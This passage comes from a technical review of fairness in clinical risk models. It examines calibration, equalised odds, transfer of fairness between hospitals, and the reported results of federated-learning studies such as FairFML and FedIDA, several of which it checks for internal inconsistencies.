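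In the extreme case, a model flags nobody who needs it, so its true positive rate is zero in every group and the gap between groups disappears. Kumar and Rose (2026) found this in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* when they applied a heart failure equation to 37,008 hospitalisations at Stanford from 2021 to 2024. The equation, which is in current use and based on national guidelines, estimates the risk of dying in hospital. It identified none of the patients who died, in any racial or ethnic group, yet its accuracy was between 93% and 96%. *Predictive frameworks for youth basketball* reports the same failure in a model of injury risk, which missed every high-risk athlete of either sex and had an equalised odds difference of 0.0005. The paper rightly does not call this result fair.

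Kumar and Rose also found gains that depended on the threshold. Giving smaller groups more weight in training, or repeating their records, raised some groups' true positive rates by up to 3 percentage points at a threshold of 50%. The gain vanished when they chose the threshold that maximised accuracy on the training data. A network should repeat its comparison at several thresholds near the one clinicians will use.

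### Calibration within each group

A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients it gives a 30% chance of an outcome go on to have that outcome. This should hold separately for women and for men, because clinicians may act on the predicted chance itself. If the model understates women's risk, a woman has to be sicker than a man to reach the same threshold. For this reason, *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) focuses on calibration when looking for patient groups that a clinical risk model serves badly.

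If outcome rates differ between the groups, calibration conflicts with the aim of the penalty. Let $\pi_g$ be the share of group $g$ with the outcome, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the mean predicted chances among patients with and without it. In a calibrated group, the overall mean prediction equals $\pi_g$, so

$$\pi_g = \pi_g\, m_1 + (1-\pi_g)\, m_0, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \frac{\pi_g}{1-\pi_g} = \frac{m_0}{1-m_1}$$

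If $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the same for both groups, then the right-hand side is too, so the groups must have the same outcome rate. The only exception is a perfect model, with $m_1 = 1$ and $m_0 = 0$. The algebra does not apply exactly to the hybrid penalty, which compares mean scores instead of mean predicted chances, but the tension is similar.

A second conflict concerns what a flag means. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome. Rearranging a formula in Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, gives

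$$\frac{\text{PPV}}{1-\text{PPV}} = \frac{\pi_g}{1-\pi_g} \times \frac{\text{true positive rate}}{\text{false positive rate}}$$

Under equalised odds, both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. If their outcome rates differ, their positive predictive values must also differ, unless the model produces no false positives or no true positives. For example, if 30% of men and 20% of women have the outcome, and the model has a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.2 for both, then 60% of flagged men have the outcome but only 47% of flagged women do.

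McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, credit these results to Kleinberg and colleagues and to Chouldechova. They describe the first result as a conflict between calibration, equalised odds and demographic parity, which is not quite right. The derivation above doesn't use demographic parity, and a calibrated model can satisfy equalised odds at a single threshold. In the example, the model could assign a chance of 60% to flagged men, 47% to flagged women, about 14% to unflagged men and about 9% to unflagged women. It would then be calibrated in both groups and satisfy equalised odds at a threshold of 30%.

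The conflict also appears in real models. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained thousands of models on chest X-rays. Among models that predict whether an X-ray is free of disease, those with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race.

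A simple check is to subtract the observed outcome rate from the mean prediction in each group. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a study of deaths in intensive care, reports a calibration gap of 2.4 percentage points among 895 Black patients and marks the group for recalibration. If about 10% of these patients died, the standard error is 1 percentage point, so the gap is probably not due to chance. But the study tested many groups without adjusting for the number of tests, and some groups will cross any fixed limit by chance.

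Recalibrating each group moves patients across the threshold, so the hospital has to measure the other gaps again afterwards.

### Local and network-wide results side by side

A model can be fair within every hospital but unfair across the network, or the reverse, so a study should report the gaps within each hospital and the gap across all patients. Many report only an average over sites. Li and colleagues report each site's gaps and their unweighted average, but not the gap for all test patients together.

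Averaging absolute local gaps over more hospitals does not remove the upward bias caused by small samples at each hospital. Suppose four hospitals each have 15 women and 31 men with the outcome, and the model is perfectly fair everywhere. The expected average absolute gap in true positive rates would still be about 0.115, compared with about 0.06 if all the patients were combined. A reader could mistake the smaller figure for evidence that local gaps cancel across the network, when the only difference is the sample size.

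Signed gaps avoid this confusion. They also allow a test of whether the hospitals really differ, using a correction that Lum and colleagues take from older statistical work:

$$\text{variance of true gaps} \approx \text{variance of measured gaps} - \text{average squared standard error}$$

If the four hospitals measure gaps of 0.20, −0.10, 0.05 and −0.05, the variance is 0.0175. This is smaller than the squared standard error of about 0.021, so chance alone can explain the differences. The average absolute gap is 0.10, but the average signed gap is only 0.025.

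Readers could calculate every gap and its uncertainty if papers published the total number of patients and the number flagged for each combination of hospital, group and outcome. Small counts may need privacy protection.

### A hospital outside the network

A model that passes these tests may still be unfair at a hospital that took no part in training. Asiaee and Aryan prove that equalised odds carries over unchanged if only the outcome rates within groups differ at the new hospital, and patients with the same group and outcome have the same mix of features as before. Demographic parity generally does not carry over. For example, a model with a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.2 for both sexes flags 30% of men and 30% of women where 20% of each have the outcome. At a hospital where the outcome rate is 30% for men and still 20% for women, it flags 35% of men and 30%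 of women, a demographic parity difference of 0.05.

Real hospitals often differ in more than outcome rates. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model on 12,024 American cases to recognise skin conditions from photographs. They measured how often its top three suggestions included the correct condition. The largest difference in this rate between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on other American patients and 12.86 points on 1,843 patients in Colombia. The Colombian patients were older, had a different mix of skin conditions, and sent different images, so none of the assumptions that guarantee fairness will transfer held.

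In their other experiment, Schrouff and colleagues tested a fairness correction on a model that predicted which intensive care patients would stay longer than three days. They trained the model on general units at a Boston hospital and adjusted its predictions to equalise odds between age groups. The correction reduced the equalised odds difference almost to zero in those units, but raised it from 0.05 to 0.16 in the same hospital's cardiac units, making the model less fair there. Fairness could be even harder to preserve at a different hospital.

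Yang and colleagues ran the largest study of this kind. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The models that predicted best in Boston also tended to predict best elsewhere, but fairness was less consistent. Models that were fairer in Boston tended to be fairer elsewhere in eight of 16 combinations of finding and patient attribute. In the other eight, the correlation between the fairness gaps in Boston and elsewhere was weakly positive in three and negative in five. A model's fairness where it was trained is therefore some evidence that it will be fair at a new hospital, but not enough to make testing there unnecessary.

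One model, trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays without disease, had almost the same false positive rate for women and men there. On Boston patients, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, so the model missed disease more often in women than in men.

Yang and colleagues also looked for a way to choose a model before seeing the new hospital's data. On average over 42 settings, the models whose internal features revealed least about a patient's group had smaller fairness gaps at new hospitals than the models with the smallest gap at the original hospital. The reported P values, as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, overstate the certainty of this result. A rank test on 42 settings cannot produce P values that small, so the calculation probably treated bootstrap samples as independent observations.

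Newer results are also discouraging. Kumar and Rose tested heart failure models on Stanford patients from 2021 to 2024, after training them on either 43,663 hospitalisations in Boston or 23,566 earlier ones at Stanford. They tried four ways of giving smaller racial and ethnic groups more influence, two of which added synthetic patients. None consistently improved the AUROC within groups, and some lowered it. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* tested a model of prolonged opioid use on patients of the US veterans' health system. Retraining improved the AUROC, but disparities remained for Hispanic patients, patients with previous opioid exposure and those with other severe illnesses.

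Such tests are still uncommon. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies, of which 35% used data from an outside centre and 14% checked fairness between groups of mothers. None tested a fairness correction prospectively. In federated learning, the sites are often artificial. Taik and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the papers they reviewed used data from the field the method was meant for.

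A network can run its own version of the test by leaving one hospital out of training. It fixes the threshold in advance, then uses the paired bootstrap to compare the models with and without the penalty on that hospital's patients. Repeating this for every hospital shows whether the gain depends on one of them. With five hospitals, even if the results were independent, a useless penalty would appear to improve fairness at three or more of them half the time, and at all five about once in 32 tries.

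## The cardiac arrest studies

Two studies have added the pairwise penalty to federated training on clinical data. In *FairFML*, Li and colleagues use it to reduce differences between women and men. In *FedIDA*, Wu and colleagues apply it to race and sex together and add oversampling. The two teams overlap, and both studies use the same 7,425 cardiac arrest patients, so *FedIDA* is not an independent check on *FairFML*.

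### One registry, divided into sites in four ways

The patients come from the registry of the Resuscitation Outcomes Consortium, a North American research network, and had a cardiac arrest outside hospital between April 2011 and June 2015. Li and colleagues kept adults who had complete records and whose hearts had started beating again before they reached hospital. Only 793 patients (10.7%) had a good outcome, defined as a score of 0 to 2 on the modified Rankin Scale at discharge, where 2 is a slight disability.

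A logistic regression predicts the outcome from seven features, which do not include sex: age, whether the cause was cardiac, whether anyone saw the arrest, whether the first heart rhythm was shockable, whether a bystander gave CPR, how long the ambulance took, and whether the crew gave adrenaline.

Li and colleagues created artificial sites by dividing the patients into four or six groups, once so that the groups differed in race and once so that they differed in age. In the six-site race split, the share of White patients ranges from 48% to 89%. In the six-site age split, mean age ranges from 59 to 71. The paper's text puts the upper end at about 80, but its table doesn't support that. Each site used 70% of its patients for training and 30% for testing.

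The next table gives averages over the sites. The central model is trained on records from all sites without a fairness penalty. The last two columns show FairFML with FedAvg and with Per-FedAvg, its personalised variant.

| Split | Measure | Central | FedAvg | FairFML | FairFML, personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, 4 sites | AUROC | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.867 | 0.870 |
| | Demographic parity difference | 0.107 | 0.100 | 0.056 | 0.059 |
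| | Equalised odds difference | 0.123 | 0.119 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| Age, 4 sites | AUROC | 0.868 | 0.869 | 0.862 | 0.863 |
| | Demographic parity difference | 0.114 | 0.115 | 0.073 | 0.061 |
| | Equalised odds difference | 0.126 | 0.123 | 0.061 | 0.062 |
| Race, 6 sites | AUROC | 0.896 | 0.892 | 0.881 | 0.882 |
| | Demographic parity difference | 0.098 | 0.104 | 0.070 | 0.055 |
| | Equalised odds difference | 0.124 | 0.116 | 0.069 | 0.051 |
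| Age, 6 sites | AUROC | 0.890 | 0.887 | 0.876 | 0.875 |
| | Demographic parity difference | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.075 | 0.061 |
| | Equalised odds difference | 0.155 | 0.146 | 0.062 | 0.059 |

Both gaps fell in every split. With FedAvg, the equalised odds difference was lower than with the central model at 19 of the 20 sites. At the other site, where it was already tiny, it rose from 0.014 to 0.032. The 20 results are not independent, because each split divides the same patients again.

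Federated training without the penalty changed little. Models that each site trained alone had average AUROCs between 0.863 and 0.896, almost the same as FedAvg, and similar fairness gaps. A thousand patients are apparently enough to train a model with seven features, so this dataset is a weak test of what a hospital gains by joining a network. Li and colleagues trained local models with the penalty when choosing $\lambda$ but report only those models' accuracy, not their fairness gaps, so a single hospital might have got the same fairness improvement without federated training.

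### The cost in AUROC

Li and colleagues report that AUROC fell by less than 0.02 relative to the central model. This is true of the averages, which fell by at most 0.015, but some individual sites lost more. With FedAvg, one site in the four-site race split fell from 0.885 to 0.862, a loss of 0.023, and one in the six-site age split lost 0.021. With the personalised variant, the largest loss at any site was 0.020.

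These losses are still small. A model with no skill has an AUROC of 0.5, so a drop from 0.885 to 0.862 removes about 6% of the model's advantage over guessing. The penalty lowered AUROC fairly consistently, at 19 of the 20 sites with FedAvg. A hospital deciding whether to join would want the figure for its own site rather than the average.

### Where "up to 65%" comes from

*FairFML* claims in its abstract that the method "improves model fairness by up to 65%" compared with the central model. The 65% is a single result from the four-site race split, where the personalised version reduced the average equalised odds difference from 0.1233 to 0.0436. With plain FedAvg, the reduction was 47%.

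Li and colleagues also write that all four of their fairness measures improved by up to 65%, but only one improved that much. The demographic parity difference fell by at most 49% in any split, and the two ratio measures rose by at most 22%. The model with the 65% improvement raised its equalised odds ratio by only 14%.

Here are the equalised odds differences behind the headline figure.

| Site | Central | FairFML, personalised |
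|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0925 | 0.0331 |
| 2 | 0.0858 | 0.0338 |
| 3 | 0.2197 | 0.0337 |
| 4 | 0.0952 | 0.0739 |
| Average | 0.1233 | 0.0436 |

More than half of the improvement comes from site 3. Without that site, the average falls by 49%.

There is also a problem with the site 3 figure itself: it doesn't fit the other numbers published for the same model at the same site. The demographic parity difference is 0.0770 and the ratio is 0.8026, so the model flagged 39% of one sex and 31% of the other. The equalised odds ratio is 0.7519. If that ratio belongs to the false positive rates, which can differ by no more than 0.0337, then the higher of the two is at most

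$$\frac{0.0337}{1 - 0.7519} \approx 0.136$$

A model that wrongly flags at most 14% of patients with a poor outcome can flag 39% of one sex only if at least 29% of patients of that sex had a good outcome. For the other sex, the minimum is 23%. But only 11% of the patients at this site had a good outcome. If the ratio instead compares true positive rates, the model correctly flagged at most 14% of the patients with a good outcome, which is impossible with its AUROC of 0.83.

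The site 2 figures clearly fail the same check, and the site 1 figures fail it narrowly. The plain FedAvg version of FairFML passes in this split but fails at one site in each of two others. The figures for the central model and for FedAvg without the penalty pass everywhere. Perhaps the FairFML figures are averages over several training runs, or come from different runs, but the paper mentions neither. Someone would have to recalculate them from the predictions to find out. Until then, the 65% figure is not reliable, and the 47% figure is safer but still lacks a margin of error.

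### How few patients the gaps depend on

Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and their tables don't show how many women and men had a good outcome, but Wu and colleagues break the same data down by race and sex. At each of their four sites, men had a good outcome more often (10% to 17%) than women (5% to 10%). If the sites were about equally large, as the overall percentages suggest, then about 570 men and 220 women had a good outcome, compared with the 320 women expected if both sexes had the same rate.

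About 66 of those women would be in the 30% of patients kept for testing. That is an average of about 16 per site in the four-site splits and 11 in the six-site splits, and each site's true positive rate for women is calculated from those few patients.

In one case, the number of patients can be worked out from the decimals. At the second site of the four-site age split, the central model has an equalised odds difference of 0.1351 and a ratio of 0.8649. These are 5/37 and 32/37, so the model flagged everyone of one sex who had a good outcome and 32 of 37 of the other. With FedAvg, the figures are 6/37 and 31/37, so it missed one more patient. The test data for this site should contain about 43 good outcomes, which leaves about six for the first sex. Missing one of those six would have changed that sex's rate by 17 percentage points.

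The 37 are almost certainly men, since men are the majority and recovered more often. So the model favoured women at this site. The published gaps have no sign, so a reader can't tell from them whether the penalty helped women or men, even though the method is meant to reduce a disadvantage for women.

Chance alone would produce gaps of this size. If a perfectly fair model found 87% of the good outcomes in both sexes, its measured gap in true positive rates would still average about 0.08 over the four sites of the race split, by the same standard-error calculation as for a single site. Much of the central model's 0.123 could therefore be noise. The personalised model's 0.044 is odder, because it is lower than the gap expected from a perfectly fair model. That could be luck, or it could come from tuning, since the user chooses the ridge weight $\gamma$ partly by its fairness figures and the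 paper describes no separate validation set. If $\gamma$ was chosen using the test patients, some of the improvement comes from selecting a lucky result.

The supplement's breakdown by race has the same weakness. Li and colleagues see "significant variations in gender disparities" between racial groups and call for methods that handle several attributes at once.

| | Patients | Equalised odds difference between sexes |
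|---|---|---|
| White | 4,945 | 0.083 |
| Black | 1,562 | 0.159 |
| Hispanic | 497 | 0.250 |
| Asian | 421 | 0.389 |

The gap grows steadily as the group gets smaller, as we would expect from noise. If these figures come from the test data, they would include about 13 Asian patients with a good outcome. A model that flagged 8 of 9 men and 2 of 4 women would have a gap of 0.389. There may also be real differences, but these numbers aren't enough to establish them.

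### What the model flagged

The central model predicted a good outcome for more than a quarter of patients, although only 10.7% had one. With a threshold of 50%, at least half of a calibrated model's positive predictions would have to be correct, so it could make them for at most about 21% of patients. Either the threshold was lower or the model overstated patients' chances. Li and colleagues don't report the threshold, which a hospital would need to judge whether the gaps apply to its own decisions.

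Averaged over the 20 sites, FairFML with FedAvg narrowed the gap between the sexes by lowering the higher flag rate and raising the lower one. The central model flagged 32% of the sex it flagged more often and 21% of the other, while FairFML with FedAvg flagged 30% and 23%. At some sites, though, the gap narrowed only because the model flagged fewer people of both sexes. At the fourth site of the six-site race split, the personalised version reduced the demographic parity difference from 0.065 to 0.027 by flagging 12% and 9% of the two sexes instead of 29% and 23%, and the ratio between the two rates got slightly worse.

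Part of the demographic parity difference should remain. If about 13% of men and 7% of women recovered well, a perfect model would have a difference of nearly 0.06, and the personalised model had about the same difference in all four splits. Reducing it further would mean predicting too few recoveries among men or too many among women.

Women and men differ in the features too. In a meta-analysis of 1.27 million cardiac arrests, *Sex differences in survival after out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2020) found that women were about four years older than men on average and more often had an arrest that nobody witnessed. *Predictors of neurological outcome after out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, an analysis of 22,416 patients from a trial by the consortium that ran the registry, links younger age, a witnessed arrest and a shockable rhythm to good neurological outcomes. A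 model using these features will give women lower scores on average, even if sex is not an input. Comparing only patients with the same outcome removes some, but not all, of this difference.

### Sites that hardly differed in sex

The splits by race and age left the sites with nearly the same proportions of men and women, and sex is the only attribute the penalty uses. The share of men ranges from 56.8% to 61.5% across the 20 sites. Wang and colleagues' heterogeneity coefficient, which limits how far the network-wide gap can exceed the local gaps, is therefore at most about 0.11, or 0.10 with the sexes in the other order. With about 30% of patients flagged, the mix of sexes could add only about 0.03 to the demographic parity difference.

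These conditions suit a local penalty. It covers only 26% of all cross pairs with four sites and 17% with six, but the sites are so similar that those pairs represent the rest well. *FairFML* does not test the harder case, in which women mostly attend one hospital and men another. Li and colleagues also report only local gaps and their average, so the network-wide gap is unknown, although here it probably isn't much larger.

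A much harder test was possible with the same data. If race had been the sensitive attribute in the six-site race split, the coefficient for White patients against all others would have been about 3.0, or 1.1 in the other order. Either value is too high for the bound to guarantee that small local gaps imply a small network-wide gap. Hospitals' patient populations differ far more in race than in sex, so a hospital network would most want to see the comparison by race.

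### FedIDA: race and sex together

Wu and colleagues divided the same patients into four sites by age and race and treated race and sex jointly as protected attributes, which gives eight groups. The share of men at these sites ranges from 46.5% to 74%, so the coefficient for sex is about 0.7 at best. This makes the test more demanding than any in *FairFML*. They also kept 10% of the data for validation, tested on 20%, and trained a small neural network as well as a logistic regression.

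The table shows averages across the sites, with the standard deviation between sites in brackets. The last column is the gap in positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who had a good outcome.

| | AUROC | Demographic parity difference | False positive rate gap | Predictive value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, FedAvg | 0.885 (0.039) | 0.174 (0.122) | 0.180 (0.097) | 0.348 (0.037) |
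| Logistic regression, FedIDA | 0.856 (0.038) | 0.133 (0.081) | 0.136 (0.081) | 0.280 (0.043) |
| Neural network, FedAvg | 0.880 (0.035) | 0.164 (0.058) | 0.118 (0.027) | 0.386 (0.147) |
| Neural network, FedIDA | 0.851 (0.029) | 0.122 (0.059) | 0.084 (0.023) | 0.333 (0.124) |

The demographic parity difference fell by about a quarter in both kinds of model. The personalised variant did about the same, with an AUROC of 0.855 and a difference of 0.131 for logistic regression. AUROC dropped by 0.029, about twice the largest average loss in *FairFML*. This drop removed 7 to 8% of the model's advantage over guessing. Wu and colleagues call it a "modest decline" in one place but write elsewhere that FedIDA reduces disparities without sacrificing predictive performance, which their own table contradicts.

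The spread between sites in the demographic parity difference (0.122 and 0.081) is larger than the improvement of 0.041. The improvement could still be real, because both models were evaluated at the same sites and the gap could have fallen at every one. But with four sites and no confidence interval for the change, it is hard to tell. The supplement's confidence intervals for each model at each site help a little, but a paired comparison would need an interval for the change itself.

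For a rare outcome, the most important fairness gap is the difference in true positive rates between groups. Wu and colleagues report false positive rates and predictive values but no true positive rates, so a reader can't tell whether FedIDA makes the model recognise patients who will recover more equally well across groups.

It is also unclear which groups they compared. Hispanic women are 0.9% of the third site's patients. If the sites are about equally large, that is about 17 women, of whom three or four would be in the test data. One patient can change the share flagged in such a group from 0 to a third, and the largest difference among eight groups would usually be far above 0.17. For the Adult census data, Wu and colleagues say they treated race as having two values. They may have done the same here when measuring the gaps, which would make the results more stable but hide what happens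 to the smallest groups.

### Oversampling without the penalty

Because FedIDA combines two changes, Wu and colleagues also tested each of them separately, with logistic regression on the cardiac arrest data.

| | AUROC | Demographic parity difference | False positive rate gap | Predictive value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.885 | 0.174 | 0.180 | 0.348 |
| Penalty only, $\lambda = 2$ | 0.858 | 0.156 | 0.165 | 0.318 |
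| Penalty only, $\lambda = 3$ | 0.851 | 0.139 | 0.150 | 0.295 |
| Oversampling only | 0.874 | 0.161 | 0.148 | 0.311 |
| Both, $\lambda = 2$ | 0.861 | 0.152 | 0.143 | 0.296 |
| Both, $\lambda = 3$ | 0.847 | 0.135 | 0.138 | 0.273 |

Oversampling alone reduced the false positive gap by 0.032 and lowered AUROC by 0.011. The penalty alone reduced the gap by 0.015 at $\lambda = 2$ and 0.030 at $\lambda = 3$, and lowered AUROC by 0.027 and 0.034, respectively. Oversampling therefore reduced the gap slightly more than the penalty did at $\lambda = 3$, with about a third of the loss in AUROC. The penalty did better on the demographic parity difference, but the advantage was clear only at $\lambda = 3$.

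Adding the penalty to oversampling helped little at $\lambda = 2$. AUROC fell by another 0.013, while the demographic parity difference improved by 0.009 and the false positive gap by 0.005. For a hospital network concerned with error rates, this is the most useful result in either paper, and it is unfavorable to the penalty. It comes from a single dataset without error bars, so the small differences in the table may not replicate.

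Wu and colleagues include another row, for both changes at $\lambda = 2.5$, with the lowest demographic parity difference (0.131) and false positive gap (0.134). They call it the best balance. Its numbers match those of the personalised variant in their main results, for which the supplement lists $\lambda = 2$, so the row probably describes a different training method and isn't a point between the rows for 2 and 3. If it does belong between them, it contradicts their statement that the gaps fall steadily as $\lambda$ rises from 2 to 3, because both gaps are larger at 3 than at 2.5.

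Oversampling is also limited because FedIDA copies patients within each batch, so it needs at least one real patient in every category. At the third site, no Hispanic woman had a good outcome, so there is no patient in that category to copy. At the fourth site, 2.1% of patients are Hispanic women, and 2.1% of those women recovered well. Only about one in 18 batches of 128 patients would include a Hispanic woman who recovered well, and every artificial patient in that category would then be a slightly altered version of her.

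The paper also presents two theorems, which prove less than their names suggest. The first, on "fairness gain", compares one fixed model's gap on the original data with its gap on the artificially balanced data. The proof assumes that balancing lowers the gap on average, and it doesn't address whether training on balanced data makes a model fairer for real patients. The second theorem states that FedIDA makes fairness measurements vary less between test sets, on the grounds that oversampling makes every group in the test data the same size. But FedIDA oversamples the training data, not the test data. Real test patients still arrive in whatever proportions the hospital sees, so a group with only three test patients still has three.

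### What the researchers concede, and the follow-up

The main weakness, which Li and colleagues acknowledge, is that they simulated the sites. They had no suitable partners for a real network, and they write that real collaborations may bring further complications. They present *FairFML* as a proof of concept and a starting point, to be followed by a study of patient outcomes. They also foresaw the problem of groups missing from some sites and suggested using synthetic data, which FedIDA later tried. The results by site are in the preprint, since the conference version is only two pages long.

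Another limit, according to Wu and colleagues, is that someone has to define the groups in advance. For attributes such as age or income, any cut-off is arbitrary and may hide differences within a group.

Some of the same researchers are now building a network of real hospitals. *Building a Global Research Network for Fair, Accountable, Interpretable, and Responsible AI* (Hong, Liew and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for a federated study of emergency care. The participating hospitals have identified more than 2 million past records, including over 1.7 million at Singapore General Hospital and over 400,000 at Duke Health in North Carolina. With that many records, the researchers could measure gaps at each hospital far more precisely than with 16 women per site. When the protocol appeared in August 2026, pilot analyses were under way and some local ethics approvals were pending. The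 researchers expected to submit the first results from several sites in mid to late 2026, with more papers in 2027.

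## Studies on health records from several hospitals

*FairFML* and *FedIDA* tested the pairwise penalty on one cardiac arrest registry, divided into simulated sites. Studies on other health records include some with real hospitals, but most use different fairness terms or none.

Three studies used data from real sites. *Addressing Algorithmic Disparity and Performance Inconsistency in Federated Learning* (Cui, Pan and colleagues, 2021) predicted which patients would stay in intensive care for more than a week and limited the racial gap at each of 11 hospitals. *Analyzing the Impact of Personalization on Fairness in Federated Learning for Healthcare* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; not the FedGFT team) predicted deaths at 42 hospitals without a fairness term. Both studies used hospitals from eICU, a database of 139,367 intensive care patients at 208 American hospitals. *HIV-PrivFed* (Rahman,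 Adarbah and colleagues, 2026) predicted HIV status among 4,716 men in 13 European cities and treated each city as a site.

Three other studies divided their data artificially. *Improving Fairness in AI Models on Electronic Health Records* (Poulain, Bin Tarek and Beheshti, 2023) used records from one Boston hospital and synthetic patients from simulated American states. *Unified fair federated learning for digital healthcare* (Zhang, Shuai and colleagues, 2023) introduced the FedUFO method and tested it on four medical datasets, including one of Brazilian COVID-19 patients. *Fair Federated Survival Analysis* (Rahman and Purushotham, 2025) predicted how long patients would survive.

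| Study | Outcome | Sites | Sensitive attribute | Fairness term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Intensive care stay over a week | 11 real hospitals | Race | Cap on each hospital's demographic parity difference |
| Wang and colleagues | Death in hospital | 42 real hospitals; 20 artificial sites | Race, sex, age | None |
| Rahman and colleagues | HIV status | 13 real cities | None | None |
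| Poulain and colleagues | Death | 5 artificial sites | Race | Hiding race from the model; more weight for sites with small gaps |
| Zhang and colleagues | Death from COVID-19 (race comparison) | Artificial | Race | More weight for groups with large errors |
| Rahman and Purushotham | Survival time | 5 artificial sites | Not used in training | More weight for patients with large errors |

### How federated training changes the gaps on its own

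Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence because they compared federated training with each hospital training alone. They chose hospitals with more than 100 deaths and trained a neural network on hourly measurements and background details, including race and sex. They repeated the comparison on MIMIC-IV, a database from one Boston hospital, after splitting the data into 20 artificial sites.

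They also tested Ditto, a personalised method. Each hospital $k$ trains its own parameters $\theta_k$ while FedAvg trains the shared parameters $w$. The hospital minimises

$$L_k(\theta_k) + \frac{\tau}{2}\,\lVert \theta_k - w \rVert^2$$

where $L_k$ is its own prediction loss and $\tau$ sets how strongly its model is pulled towards the shared one. At $\tau = 0$ the hospital trains alone, and with a very large $\tau$ it ends up with the shared model.

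The table shows averages over sites for predictions made 24 hours into the stay. The gaps are equalised odds differences.

| | Trained alone | FedAvg | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 real hospitals: AUROC | 0.779 | 0.817 | 0.820 |
| Gap by race | 0.694 | 0.262 | 0.274 |
| Gap by sex | 0.189 | 0.119 | 0.116 |
| Gap by age | 0.267 | 0.150 | 0.159 |
| 20 artificial sites: AUROC | 0.753 | 0.837 | 0.829 |
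| Gap by race | 0.547 | 0.420 | 0.478 |
| Gap by sex | 0.110 | 0.095 | 0.125 |
| Gap by age | 0.135 | 0.109 | 0.120 |

At the real hospitals, FedAvg improved AUROC and reduced every gap by more than a third. With personalisation, the gaps did not differ significantly from FedAvg's at the real hospitals and were all somewhat larger at the artificial sites.

Part of FedAvg's improvement may come from flagging fewer patients. A hospital with 100 deaths has about 15 in its test data. Even if a model caught half of the deaths among both women and men, chance would produce an average measured gap of about 0.21 at that hospital, and about 0.10 at a hospital with 400 deaths. But for predictions made after 48 hours, FedAvg's average gap in true positive rates between the sexes was only 0.084. That is hard to explain unless the model caught nearly all of the deaths or very few. With an AUROC of 0.79,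 catching nearly all of them would have meant flagging a large share of patients, and the model's average demographic parity difference of 0.016 suggests that it flagged very few. The models trained alone had larger gaps in true positive rates (0.195) and demographic parity (0.050), which is consistent with flagging more patients. Wang and colleagues report gaps but not the rates behind them, so the size of this effect is unknown.

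The racial gaps are even less certain, because they are the largest difference between any two of several groups, some of them tiny.

Some evidence also suggests a real change in what the models learned. Wang and colleagues estimated how much each input contributed to the predictions at the hospital with the largest gap. Race contributed more in the model that the hospital trained alone than in the shared or personalised model. They suggest that a model trained on one hospital's records can overfit to biased patterns in them. This is plausible, but they examined only one hospital this way.

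Federated training did not narrow the racial gap in the COVID-19 data. Zhang and colleagues report a gap of 0.300 when sites trained alone, 0.318 with FedAvg and 0.265 with pooled records. However, FedAvg raised the true positive rate in the worst-off group from 12% to 36%. If the gap is the difference in true positive rates between two groups, the better-off group's rate also rose, from about 42% to 68%, and the gap alone doesn't show these large gains. The gap's name, "equal opportunity", refers to true positive rates, but the formula that Zhang and colleagues print for it compares predictive values.

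Poulain and colleagues also found smaller gaps with FedAvg than with local training, but all their models already included a fairness term. Their results show that federated training can make such a term work better, but they don't show that it narrows gaps by itself.

### What a fairness term adds

Cui and colleagues set a separate cap on each hospital's demographic parity difference and trained a logistic regression in two stages:

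1. They look for the model with the lowest loss at the hospital where it predicts worst. If any hospital exceeds its cap, the next step reduces the largest excess without raising that loss. Otherwise, the step lowers the loss.
2. They then lower the average loss over all the hospitals, without raising it at any of them or breaking a cap.

To make the gap change smoothly during training, they count a patient with predicted chance $p$ as

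$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{10}}$$

of a positive prediction. This is 0.5 for a predicted chance of 50% and 0.98 for one of 60%, so it is much closer to a yes-or-no decision than the raw scores in the pairwise penalty are.

They compared the caps with a version of FedAvg whose loss includes a fairness penalty for every hospital. The figures below are percentages, averaged over five random splits of the data, with standard deviations in brackets.

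| | Mean accuracy | Accuracy at the worst hospital | Largest gap at any hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg with fairness penalties | 67.6 (0.9) | 59.3 (1.2) | 11.0 (4.5) |
| Caps of 10 points | 69.1 (1.3) | 61.4 (0.3) | 9.3 (1.4) |
| Caps of 5 points | 69.1 (1.5) | 60.9 (0.5) | 6.8 (1.1) |

With caps of 5 points, the largest gap was 4.2 points smaller than with the penalties, a difference of about two standard errors. The penalties gave erratic results, so they may have done as well as the caps on some splits. With two other methods, neither designed to limit gaps at each hospital, the largest gaps were 11.5 and 11.9 points.

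The table does not include a model without a fairness term, but another experiment gives a rough baseline. Without caps, the largest gap was about 20 points and accuracy at the worst hospital was about 62%. After Cui and colleagues tightened each hospital's cap in steps to a fifth of its original gap, the largest gap fell to about 5 points and accuracy at the worst hospital fell to about 60%.

This is the best evidence so far that a fairness term can work at real hospitals, but the largest gap was 6.8 points, so at least one hospital exceeded its 5-point cap. The paper doesn't report how many patients stayed longer than a week, so it is unclear how much better 69% accuracy is than giving every patient the same prediction. Demographic parity also isn't an obvious aim, because some groups may need longer stays. Cui and colleagues tested equal true positive rates only on income data.

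Makhija and colleagues add a demographic parity penalty at each site. They tested this method on records from several hospital locations, predicting how treatments would affect patients, and report that it helped there too.

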